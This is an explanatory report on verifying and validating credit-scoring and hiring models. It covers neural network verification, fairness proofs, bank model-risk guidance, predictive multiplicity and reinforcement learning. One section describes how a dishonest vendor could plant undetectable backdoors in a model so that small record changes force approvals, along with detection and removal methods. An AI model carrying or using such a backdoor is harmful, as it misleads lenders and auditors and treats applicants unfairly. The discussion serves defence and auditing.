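Most of the best current methods calculate with ranges. For example, the lender might want to prove that the two-unit network with the weight of −1 declines everyone who has one or two missed payments and uses at least 80% of their credit. For this group, the sum for *h*₁, 2*u* + *d* − 1, lies between 1.6 and 3. The sum for *h*₂, *u* + *d* − 3, lies between −1.2 and 0, so *h*₂ is always zero. The score *f* is therefore between 0.2 and 3, above the cutoff of −1 for everyone in the group. This one calculation proves the claim without listing records or cases.

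Ranges can be too wide to be useful. For applicants with four to seven missed payments and any level of card use, *h*₁ lies between 3 and 8 and *h*₂ between 1 and 5. Combining the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂ gives a lower bound for *f* of −3 + 6 − 5 = −2, which is below the cutoff. The true minimum is higher, at 2, because *h*₁ is lowest at four missed payments and *h*₂ is highest at seven, so no applicant has both values.

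The verifier can fix this by splitting the group and calculating a bound for each part. For four or five missed payments the lower bound is 0, and for six or seven it is 2. Both are above −1, so the lender declines everyone in the group. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem into smaller parts. If it finds a counterexample along the way, the property fails.

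Modern verifiers also get tighter bounds from each calculation by keeping a linear formula in the inputs for as long as they can, instead of a plain range. In the example, both units are active for all applicants with four to seven missed payments, so the formula −2 + 3*u* + *d* gives the minimum of 2 without splitting. Where a unit may be active for some records and inactive for others, the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines. It can then split on whether the unit is active, which works better than splitting the inputs when there are many inputs, according to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026).

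In the worst case, a verifier still has to split the problem an exponential number of times. In practice, people set a time limit, so the verifier may return "unknown".

### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between verifiers. The best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors. The largest network entered was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the tools could not necessarily answer every question about it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some questions about this network let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 color values change.

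A better indication comes from six much smaller image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether slight changes to the image could change the classifier's answer. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts (5%), and on 14% of attempts for the worst of the six networks.

Transformers are even harder to verify. One set of problems in the competition used two image transformers that their designers had kept shallow and narrow, with about 70,000 parameters each. An employer who scores CVs with a large language model is using a transformer with perhaps a million or more times as many parameters.

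Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once in more than 3,000 problems, while an early version of another tool did so 955 times. Some disagreements come from rounding, since many verifiers treat numbers as exact but the computer running the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal requiring tools to produce a proof for each property they report as verified.

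Networks for credit and similar data are usually much smaller than image classifiers, so the prospects are better. Kim and colleagues tried to verify individual fairness, which they define as the requirement that changing only a protected attribute never changes the decision. They tested 32 networks trained on four public datasets, and their tool calculated the share of possible records for which it could prove the property:

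| Data | Inputs | Protected attribute | Networks | Records proved fair | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | age | 5 | 33–99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Bank marketing | 16 | age | 8 | 84–96% | 71 seconds |
| Census income | 13 | gender | 12 | 19–91% | 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | 6 | race | 7 | 97–98% | 101 seconds |

The researchers trained the COMPAS networks on data about defendants, and these networks are not the commercial COMPAS system. They had up to 10,000 hidden units, far more than the other networks, but only six inputs, so the tool could reach a proof for every record. It proved that changing the defendant's recorded race would change the prediction for 2 to 3% of records and would not change it for the rest.

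The tool found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none of them was completely fair in this sense. On one of the credit networks, it took seven seconds, found 25,963 counterexamples, proved 58% of the possible records fair and left the rest undecided. Fairify, an older tool, took eight minutes on the same network and proved only 3% of the records fair.

These are shares of possible records, and the calculation counts every combination of inputs equally, including many that no real applicant has. A network that is fair for 98% of the combinations might therefore be fair for more or fewer than 98% of applicants. A high share also doesn't mean a model is good. The credit network with the highest share, 99.8%, was the least accurate of the five, and a model that refused every applicant would score 100%.

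Networks can be trained so that their properties are easier to prove. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports networks for the bank and credit data that Fairify could prove fair for all records, in 4.2 and 2.3 minutes. Their accuracy was 71% and 76%. The ordinary networks in *FairQuant* reached 88 to 90% on the bank data and 69 to 75% on the credit data, although the two papers may have measured accuracy differently. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) corrects a network's output without changing the network. Each time the network scores a record, a verifier searches for violations of monotonicity, and the program uses them to adjust the result so that the final scores are monotonic. Some models are also easier to verify by design.

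Most of this research is about neural networks, but models built from many trees can also be hard to verify. A single tree with 16 leaves is easy to verify because one can compare all the leaves. Five hundred boosted trees with 16 leaves each could in principle combine in 16^500 ways. Most of these combinations contradict themselves, but the verifier still faces the same kind of growth as with ReLU units.

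### When the parameters are uncertain

All these methods assume that the verifier knows the parameters exactly. But the parameters in use may differ slightly from those in the file, because engineers round them to save memory, a fault flips a bit, or an analog chip stores them imprecisely. A lender might therefore want a proof that covers every set of parameters within some tolerance of those in the file.

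For the loan model this is easy. If each parameter could be off by 0.1 in either direction, an extra missed payment would still add at least 0.4 + 1.4*u* to the score. With several layers it is much harder, because the unknown parameters multiply one another. Suppose a network multiplies *u* by one weight and then the result by another. If the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6*u*, which is linear, but if neither weight is known exactly, the output is a product of three unknowns.

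If a network's units pass on their sums without the max function and its parameters are known, verification is easy because each output is one weighted sum of the inputs. Standard methods solve the problem in polynomial time. If the parameters can vary, Wurm proved in September 2026, finding out whether any combination of parameters and inputs gives a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are called ∃ℝ-complete and are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. The usual encodings for verifiers don't work here because they rely on linear formulas. Making the tolerance smaller doesn't make the problem easier, even if it shrinks as the network grows.

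The proof uses parameters that the network applies in two places, and Wurm leaves open whether the result holds if every parameter appears only once, or if only one parameter is uncertain. Like the other hardness results, it is about the worst case. But it shows that a verifier built for fixed parameters can't simply treat uncertain ones as extra inputs.

### What should be verified?

A verifier can check a property only if it is written as a formula. "More missed payments never improve the score" can be written this way, but there is no formula for "this applicant received a fair assessment", and people disagree about what would count as fair.

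One property to verify is individual fairness, which *FairQuant* defines as a model giving the same decision when only a protected attribute, such as age, changes. A lender can fully satisfy this definition for age by leaving age out of the inputs. But if the model still uses the number of years since the applicant first opened a bank account, it may treat young and old people almost as differently as before. A proof that the model is individually fair would be correct, but an applicant could reasonably object that it doesn't rule out this difference in treatment.

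Group fairness compares results across groups, for example by requiring equal approval rates. This check would expose the model that relies on the age of a bank account. But a lender could meet the requirement by turning down reliable borrowers in the group with the higher rate. Checking group fairness also requires an assumption about how common each kind of applicant is, and the result can be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

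Wurm describes a similar problem with privacy. One can require that a secret part of the record have no effect at all on the output, but he calls this "the wrong specification for a trained model", because training will nearly always leave some tiny dependence. People want the secret to have no appreciable effect, and in his analysis that property is a step higher on the scale of difficulty than having no effect at all.

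The recorded outcome is also a problem, because training and validation both depend on it. A lender has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused. An employer may train a model on past performance ratings when it wants to know who did good work. If managers underrated people who worked from home, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will underrate them too, and comparing its predictions with the ratings will show no error. Creel's example of a risk score based on arrests has the same problem. No verifier can detect this problem from the parameters, because they may have been fitted correctly to the recorded data.

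Formal proof is most useful for narrow rules that nearly everyone accepts. For example, a lender can prove that extra missed payments never improve an applicant's score and that scores stay within a certain range. Determining whether the model judges people well requires other kinds of evidence.

### How banks validate models

In the United States, banking regulators publish guidance on how banks should manage their models. The main document was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. Many descriptions of bank practice still refer to SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management*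 (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance divides validation into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and the tests its developers ran. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the loan model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 7% chance of default, about 70 should default, and random variation would usually leave the number between 54 and 86. If 95 default, the model probably needs attention. Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and the economy change.

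The reviewers should be independent enough to object to a model and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows them to use it before validation if the business need is urgent. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limits and might restrict its use.

None of this verifies a model in the sense of proving it correct. According to the guidance, "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so wrongly refusing a few hundred good customers may count as a minor risk, even if the refusals matter a great deal to those customers.

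The guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, including the tree-based models and neural networks that banks use for credit scoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and changing too quickly.

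For those systems, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework on November 4, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions, among other uses, and suggests that examiners look for stronger controls and more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences. It confirms that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework doesn't set new supervisory expectations for banks. So a bank that scored applicants with a language model would have a guide to what OCC examiners may ask about, but no binding standard for validating the model.

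Many banks buy their models from vendors, who may refuse to disclose the code, data or method. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, and to monitor its results. Cryptographic methods can let a vendor prove some facts about a model without revealing it.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

A dishonest vendor could plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden flaw that lets anyone who knows about it control the output by slightly changing a person's record. The model works normally for everyone else. The vendor might, for example, sell refused applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval.

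In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, in Wurm's summary, that someone can plant a backdoor in a neural network so that no efficient method can tell the network from an honestly trained one, given standard cryptographic assumptions. If auditors can only submit records and see scores, the proof applies to any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. If they have full access to the parameters, it covers only certain types of model whose training starts from randomly drawn features, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve.

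The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs of specific properties. A lender that has verified monotonicity knows that nobody can get a better score by adding missed payments, whatever the vendor intended. If a backdoor breaks the property and the theorem applies, an efficient verifier won't find the violation and will have to return "unknown".

Wurm's own result is about a simpler kind of backdoor, a fixed pattern that forces the same decision whatever the rest of the record contains. Because the pattern must work for all records, a detector has to solve a complete verification problem for each candidate pattern. Wurm proves that, for patterns made from a finite set of values, this search is harder than ordinary verification under standard assumptions, and that no method can always complete it with a manageable number of calls to a verifier. He also shows that a common shortcut, letting the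 values in the pattern vary continuously, can raise false alarms because the search may find an in-between value that triggers the decision but that no real record could contain. Pham and Sun's more limited procedure combines sampling with proof to certify that no pattern of a given shape succeeds more than a given share of the time.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed how to do this when the true relationship between records and outcomes is simple enough, for instance close to a linear formula. Without access to the parameters, their method runs the model on other records and uses those scores to compute a corrected score for the original one, so a flaw that affects only a few records has little influence. But a bank would have to know that the true relationship has the required form, and if default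 risk were close to linear in the inputs, the bank would have had little reason to buy a complicated model.

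## Why do equally accurate models score the same person differently?

Two credit models might follow the same rules and make equally few mistakes, yet disagree about whether to approve the same applicant. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Proving that a model follows certain rules therefore does not show that it is the only acceptable model.

### The Rashomon set

Past records and an accuracy target rarely narrow the choice to one model. Let *E*(*m*) be the share of people for whom model *m* predicts the wrong outcome, *E*(min) the lowest share that any model of the chosen type can reach, and *ε* a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

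*E*(*m*) ≤ *E*(min) + *ε*

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to a crime contradict one another. The tolerance is there because the model with the fewest errors on past records may not be the best one for new applicants.

Suppose two models each misclassify 10 of the same 100 applicants, but they are wrong about different people:

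| Applicants | Model A | Model B | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | right | right | same |
| 10 | wrong | right | different |
| 10 | right | wrong | different |

Both models are 90% accurate, but for 20 applicants the outcome depends on which one the lender uses. If both models were wrong about the same four applicants, the number would be 12, because they would make the same decision about those four.

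Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures for a whole Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different outcome from at least one other model in the set than from the lender's current model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose outcomes could change if the lender replaced its current model with one other model from the set. With only models A and B, both measures are 20%. If the set grows to ten models, each wrong about a different ten applicants, discrepancy is still 20% but ambiguity is 100%, because one model gets each applicant's outcome wrong and the other nine get it right.

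Two models can give different yes-or-no decisions about a person only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed twice the error rate of the best model, plus *ε*. If the best model is wrong about 1% of people, an equally accurate model can differ from it on at most 2%. Predictions about people are seldom that accurate. The best models that Marx and colleagues trained to predict rearrest and similar outcomes were wrong in 31 to 38% of cases.

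### Where the differences come from

One cause is the random seed, a number that determines the random choices a training program makes, including a network's starting weights. In the earlier example with card use this month and last month, different starting weights led to models that fitted the records equally well but scored some customers very differently.

The choice of inputs can have a similar effect. An engineer who notices that this month's and last month's card-use figures are nearly identical may drop either one. If the remaining input has a weight of 2, a customer whose card use fell from 0.9 last month to 0.1 this month has 0.2 added to their risk score in a model that uses this month's figure and 1.8 in one that uses last month's. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) lists other choices that developers could reasonably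 make differently, such as how to prepare the data, what type of model to train and when to stop training.

Small changes in the sample matter most where there are few similar people to learn from. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree holds 20 past borrowers, five of whom defaulted. The model gives new applicants at that leaf a 25% probability of default, and the lender approves them because its cutoff is about 27%. If one more of the 20 had defaulted, the probability would be 30% and the lender would decline the same applicants. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) separates this cause from the others because the developer can't control it.

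Sometimes the formula is too simple for the data. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no inputs, *a* and *b*, with 25 people for each combination. In credit terms, suppose everyone with exactly one "yes" defaults and everyone else repays. A weighted sum of *a* and *b* can be right about at most three of the four groups, so four models tie at 75% accuracy, each wrong about a different group. Everyone's prediction therefore depends on which model is used, so ambiguity is 100%. Adding an interaction term makes a perfect model possible, since *a* + *b* − 2*ab* equals 1 for all the defaulters and 0 for everyone else. Multiplicity can therefore indicate that a better model is available.

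Even one trained model can give different decisions on different computers, because computers round numbers in different ways. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a language model with 4 billion parameters on 204,204 records of income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital stays. Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as more precise 64-bit arithmetic in every case. A faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 38% of the cases affected on either processor were affected on both.

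Larger changes came from a setup that stores numbers in 8 bits to save memory. Under this setup, a 24-billion-parameter model that predicted whether people were employed selected 54% of them instead of 45%. The setup also rounds the model's parameters and uses different software, so Zhang and Chu don't attribute the difference to arithmetic alone.

### How many people are affected

Marx and colleagues searched eight datasets on American defendants and prisoners for linear models whose error was within one percentage point of the lowest possible. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on defendants scored by COMPAS, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. When they trained 1,100 models on the same data by varying the settings of a standard program, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy was 7%. A developer who trains a few models and sees little difference between them therefore hasn't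 shown that models across the Rashomon set differ little.

Conflicting scores affect some groups more than others. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studies models that output a probability, reports a different pattern for rearrest, with 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Which group is most affected evidently depends on the data and the method of measurement.

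Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less multiplicity in Catalonia, where prison staff have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They trained 78 possible replacements for the tool, with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

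These figures are compatible because a person counts toward ambiguity even if only one of the 78 models gives a different answer, in which case only 77 of the 3,003 pairs of models conflict. Most conflicts in Catalonia concerned people close to the cutoff, although the models' parameters varied widely. Singh and Castillo required every model to be monotonic and to treat groups similarly, and they suggest these requirements may have helped by ruling out some alternative models.

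### The same decision on different grounds

Two models can also agree about a person while relying on different inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in networks trained on five datasets: spoken letters, handwritten digits, waveforms and two sets of images. None of these networks evaluated people.

For each dataset and training setup, they trained pools of 100 networks that varied only one of three things: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). In a further pool, all three varied. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50% among networks of similar accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the other image dataset, it was usually below 20%.

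Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same case, used four methods to estimate how much each input had contributed, and checked how many of the most important inputs the two networks shared. In the first three datasets, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest. Those networks also tended to differ most in their answers, even though fewer of them were accurate enough to enter the Rashomon set. The number of accurate models is therefore a poor guide to how much their answers, or the inputs behind those answers, will vary.

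The evidence about what the networks base their outputs on is indirect, because different methods of estimating importance can give different results for the same network. So Apicella and colleagues don't treat a low overlap as proof that two networks work differently inside.

### An experiment in college admissions

If a person makes the final decision, it may not matter which model produced the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. The university had made standardized tests optional and wanted another signal to help officers decide which applications to look at first. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, but no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

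The researchers trained two boosted-tree models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. They tested both models on applicants from the previous year whom neither had trained on. The first model ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% of the time, and the second did so 87.8% of the time. Yet the models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment, and the scores were at least three points apart for about a fifth of all applicants.

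Because deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each application, without telling them which model it came from. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

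The effect also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores. When the first model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower score. (The paper lists this effect as negative, which doesn't match the admission rates beside it.) When the second model's score was five points higher, the university admitted none of the applicants shown with the higher score and 4.7% of the others. A dozen such comparisons, some based on few applicants, are likely to produce a few large differences by chance.

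The experiment rules out an average effect much above one percentage point. But an extra point would raise a 4% chance of admission to 5%, which would matter to an applicant. The experiment also can't show whether officers gave the scores little weight or used them but discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues point out that admission rates rose with the displayed score, but this would happen even if nobody read the scores, because strong applicants tend to get both high scores and offers.

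The result may not hold where scores have more influence. Lee and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences in Virginia. When a bank approves or declines a small loan automatically, no officer can disregard the score.

### Why this model?

Suppose a lender uses model A, which declines an applicant whom model B would approve. The lender may be able to explain A's score completely, but it may have used A only because an engineer trained it first, or because the random seed was 1 and not 2. That explains how the refusal came about, but it doesn't justify treating the applicant worse than B would have. Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability", according to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026).

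Every cutoff is partly arbitrary, but people can give reasons for choosing one, whereas nobody can sensibly argue for one seed over another. A committee that declines people after three missed payments could have chosen four, and its members can debate the number. Conflict between models is easier to accept in borderline cases, because any decision about them would be hard to defend with confidence. The conflicts often do involve such cases, as they did in Catalonia. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) likewise treats conflict between good models as a possible sign that a case is difficult. But this reasoning doesn't cover the applicants in the admissions experiment whose scores were three or more points apart.

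An explanation of A's score also doesn't show whether A is unusual. Marx and colleagues therefore want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as error rates. It would be useful for an individual to know how many of the other good models agree with A, and this might also matter in an appeal. Software that explains scores can add variation even when the model stays the same.

### Choosing among equals

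A lender could combine the scores of many models so that its decision depends less on any one seed, but it would have to choose how to combine them. If three models put an applicant's chance of default at 20%, 25% and 60%, and the cutoff is 27%, the lender would approve the loan by majority vote but refuse it using the average, which is 35%. Singh and Castillo also object that a combination of models is harder to interpret than a single one.

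Haghighat and colleagues propose changing the models' predictions until they agree. Their program finds two models that differ widely and uses recorded outcomes to see which does worse on the cases where they differ. It then moves that model's predictions toward the outcomes and the average of all the models. They tried this with 25 models on each of four datasets. The frequency of cases in which two models' probabilities differed by more than five percentage points fell by 91 to 99.8%. Compared with averaging the models, accuracy fell by 0.7% on the COMPAS data and rose by 0.3 to 2.6% on the other three datasets.

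However, the models can agree and still be wrong. If they all underestimate the same group, there is no conflict for the program to correct. The program also needs outcomes for the disputed cases, and a lender has none for applicants it refused.

Another option is to give no prediction when the models disagree too much. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes a combined model that does this, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes the same research, calls some of the decisions this model is meant to prevent "effectively *arbitrary*". In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that abstaining in this way reduced multiplicity and improved accuracy. Some improvement is expected when a model can skip hard cases. People whose cases are skipped still need a decision, and if the 78 models in Catalonia had to be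 unanimous, staff would have to assess about 30% of prisoners without a prediction. People in groups with higher ambiguity would also have to wait for a human decision more often.

The lender could instead pick the simplest or fairest model in the Rashomon set. Heilmann and colleagues mention earlier research that describes the set as an opportunity because choosing such a model may sacrifice little accuracy. This gives the lender a reason for its choice, but more than one model may still qualify. When Marx and colleagues used a fairness measure to choose among equally accurate models on the COMPAS data, 102 models were still within 1% of the best.

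Choosing a model at random for each person at least makes it clear that the choice is arbitrary. If many lenders used the same model, an unlucky applicant might be refused by all of them. Separate random choices would make that less likely. But Singh and Castillo cite research showing that people often dislike random selection. In the tests by Haghighat and colleagues, random selection also lowered accuracy by about 1 to 4% compared with averaging.

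For prisoners, Singh and Castillo prefer to use the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with single models trained without the fairness requirement, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, mostly because 71% of the people in the test did not reoffend. When reoffenders and non-reoffenders counted equally, accuracy barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%.

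Part of the benefit may also come from correcting scores that were too high. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because the five years needed to confirm that the others had not reoffended were not yet over. Adding another model to the pool can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so the result depends partly on how many models the prison service decides to train.

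## What does reinforcement learning change?

The training described so far uses past cases with known outcomes. A bank can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program makes decisions and adjusts its parameters according to the results. Each thing the program can do is an action, its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the reward is a number that measures the result, such as the profit from a customer. Training changes the parameters to maximize the expected reward.

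### One update

Suppose a bank's policy can either raise a cardholder's credit limit or leave it alone. A single parameter, *θ*, sets the probability of a raise:

*π* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*))

At first *θ* is 0, so the probability is 50%. The policy happens to raise the limit, and over the next year the bank earns 100 from this customer, although it had expected 40. After a raise, a standard update is

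*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *η* × (reward − expected reward) × (1 − *π*)

With a step size *η* of 0.01, *θ* becomes 0.01 × 60 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability of a raise goes up to 57%. If the customer had instead defaulted and cost the bank 500, *θ* would have dropped to −2.5 and the probability to 8%. Because one case can have such a large effect, engineers average over many cases and limit the size of each step. In a real policy, a model with many parameters calculates the probabilities from the customer's record, and each update is a gradient step on all the parameters.

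An engineer who trains an ordinary credit model can compare each borrower's predicted risk with what that borrower did. A policy can't be checked this way, because the bank knows that it earned 100 after raising a customer's limit, but not what it would have earned otherwise. The reward may also come late and depend on many decisions. If the bank raised a customer's limit in January, April and July and the customer defaulted in December, the bank can't tell from its records which raise caused the default, or whether any of them did.

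### Interviewing people to learn about them

The simplest problems of this kind are called bandits, after slot machines. Each decision produces its own reward, and the program learns only about the action it took. It has to balance exploitation (choosing what has worked before) against exploration (trying something it has less data on).

Suppose an employer has hired 40 of the 200 North College graduates it interviewed and none of the five from South College. A model trained on these records might predict that North graduates have a 20% chance of being hired and South graduates 0%. But even if the true rate for South were 30%, five interviews would produce no hires about 17% of the time. An employer that always interviews the graduates with the higher predicted chance will never interview another one from South, so it won't find out if the prediction is wrong.

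A bandit method can add a bonus that shrinks with more interviews, such as 1.96/√*n* after *n* interviews. North then scores 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34 and South scores 0 + 0.88 = 0.88, so the next interviews go to South graduates. If the employer hires 30 of the next 100, South stays ahead with a score of 0.48. If the employer hires none of them, South's score falls to 0.19 and the interviews go back to North.

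Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a more elaborate version on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of their résumés, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. Using applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They then used it in two ways on 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019. One version simply picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The other ranked them by

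score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*

where *B* is larger the more a record differs from the average one, especially in inputs that seldom vary. Both versions retrained after every 100 applicants, and both picked as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Prediction only | Prediction plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those picked | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
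| Women's share of those picked | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants. The formula contains no diversity target, although race, ethnicity and gender were among the inputs. When the researchers removed those inputs, the version with the bonus still picked more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

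The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because the company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models picked. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' results from interviewed applicants with similar records. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted strengths that the data don't show. The researchers could test this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden strengths, the few people whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews, but they didn't.

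That is good evidence that the models would have found more people the company wanted to hire, but weaker evidence that they would have found better workers, since hiring depends on the judgment of the company's own managers. The experiment also used old records, so the bonus did not affect any applicant's chances.

Li and colleagues looked for companies that use bandit methods in hiring and found no reports of any. According to the trade publication Computer Weekly, LinkedIn's engineers use reinforcement learning, among other techniques, to improve the company's hiring software, but that doesn't mean the software recommends people in order to learn about them.

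In lending, *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) proposes treating loan approval as a bandit problem and tests the idea numerically. *Multi-Treatment-DML* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a live example, a system that chooses each borrower's credit limit, interest rate and repayment period in the personal-loan business of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. The system predicts the effects of an offer with causal statistics rather than reinforcement learning proper, and it normally makes the offer with the highest predicted value over three months. But DiDi reserves some decisions for exploration, so a borrower may get an offer whose purpose is to gather information. The company's profit was 10% higher than under its previous strategy.

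### Credit limits and debts

Policies that make a series of decisions about the same person are a harder case, because each decision changes the situation for the next. Credit limits are an obvious candidate for such a policy. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) reports that about 12% of American credit cards get a higher limit each year, and that banks initiate about 80% of these increases. The economists could not see the banks' algorithms, so their data don't show whether any bank uses reinforcement learning to set limits.

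Published work suggests that few banks use reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) reported few attempts to test such methods on banking problems. *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025) still described adoption in banking as limited. Bousoulas and Grassitelli, who work at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, trained their own policies on simulated customers.

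One reinforcement learning policy for setting credit limits uses five inputs: the customer's current probability of default, the cumulative probability of default over 12 months, the share of the limit in use, the three-month trend in that share, and the limit itself. It multiplies the limit by one of ten numbers from 1.00 to 1.40, so it can raise or keep a limit but never lower it. During training, it sometimes acts at random to explore. The reward is revenue minus losses, summed over all customers in the portfolio, and the aim is to maximize profit over 24 months.

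Bousoulas and Grassitelli compress the reward with the function tanh(*r*/2000) to keep training stable. A loss of 6,000 becomes −0.995 and a loss of 10,000 becomes −0.9999, so the policy has almost no incentive to prefer the smaller loss. This is a human decision about how much large losses matter, and someone who inspected only the finished parameters would have trouble finding it.

Some organizations have used reinforcement learning to collect debts. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) reports that Abe and colleagues built a system to manage tax collection for New York State in 2010, with expected savings of $100 million over three years. *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025) describes a system that a large financial institution uses to set discounts for people who owe it money. Two examples are too few to show how common such systems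 are.

### Graders trained by reward

Reward-based training probably affects people's evaluations most often through language models. Developers of commercial language models routinely use this training, so an employer that scores interviews with one of these models is probably using a reward-trained system, even if nobody trained it for that task.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained a language model to grade school essays. They used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same task. For each essay, the model produces eight responses, each with written feedback and a score. The reward depends on how close the score is to a human's. For essays marked from 2 to 12, the reward is minus the number of points between the two scores.

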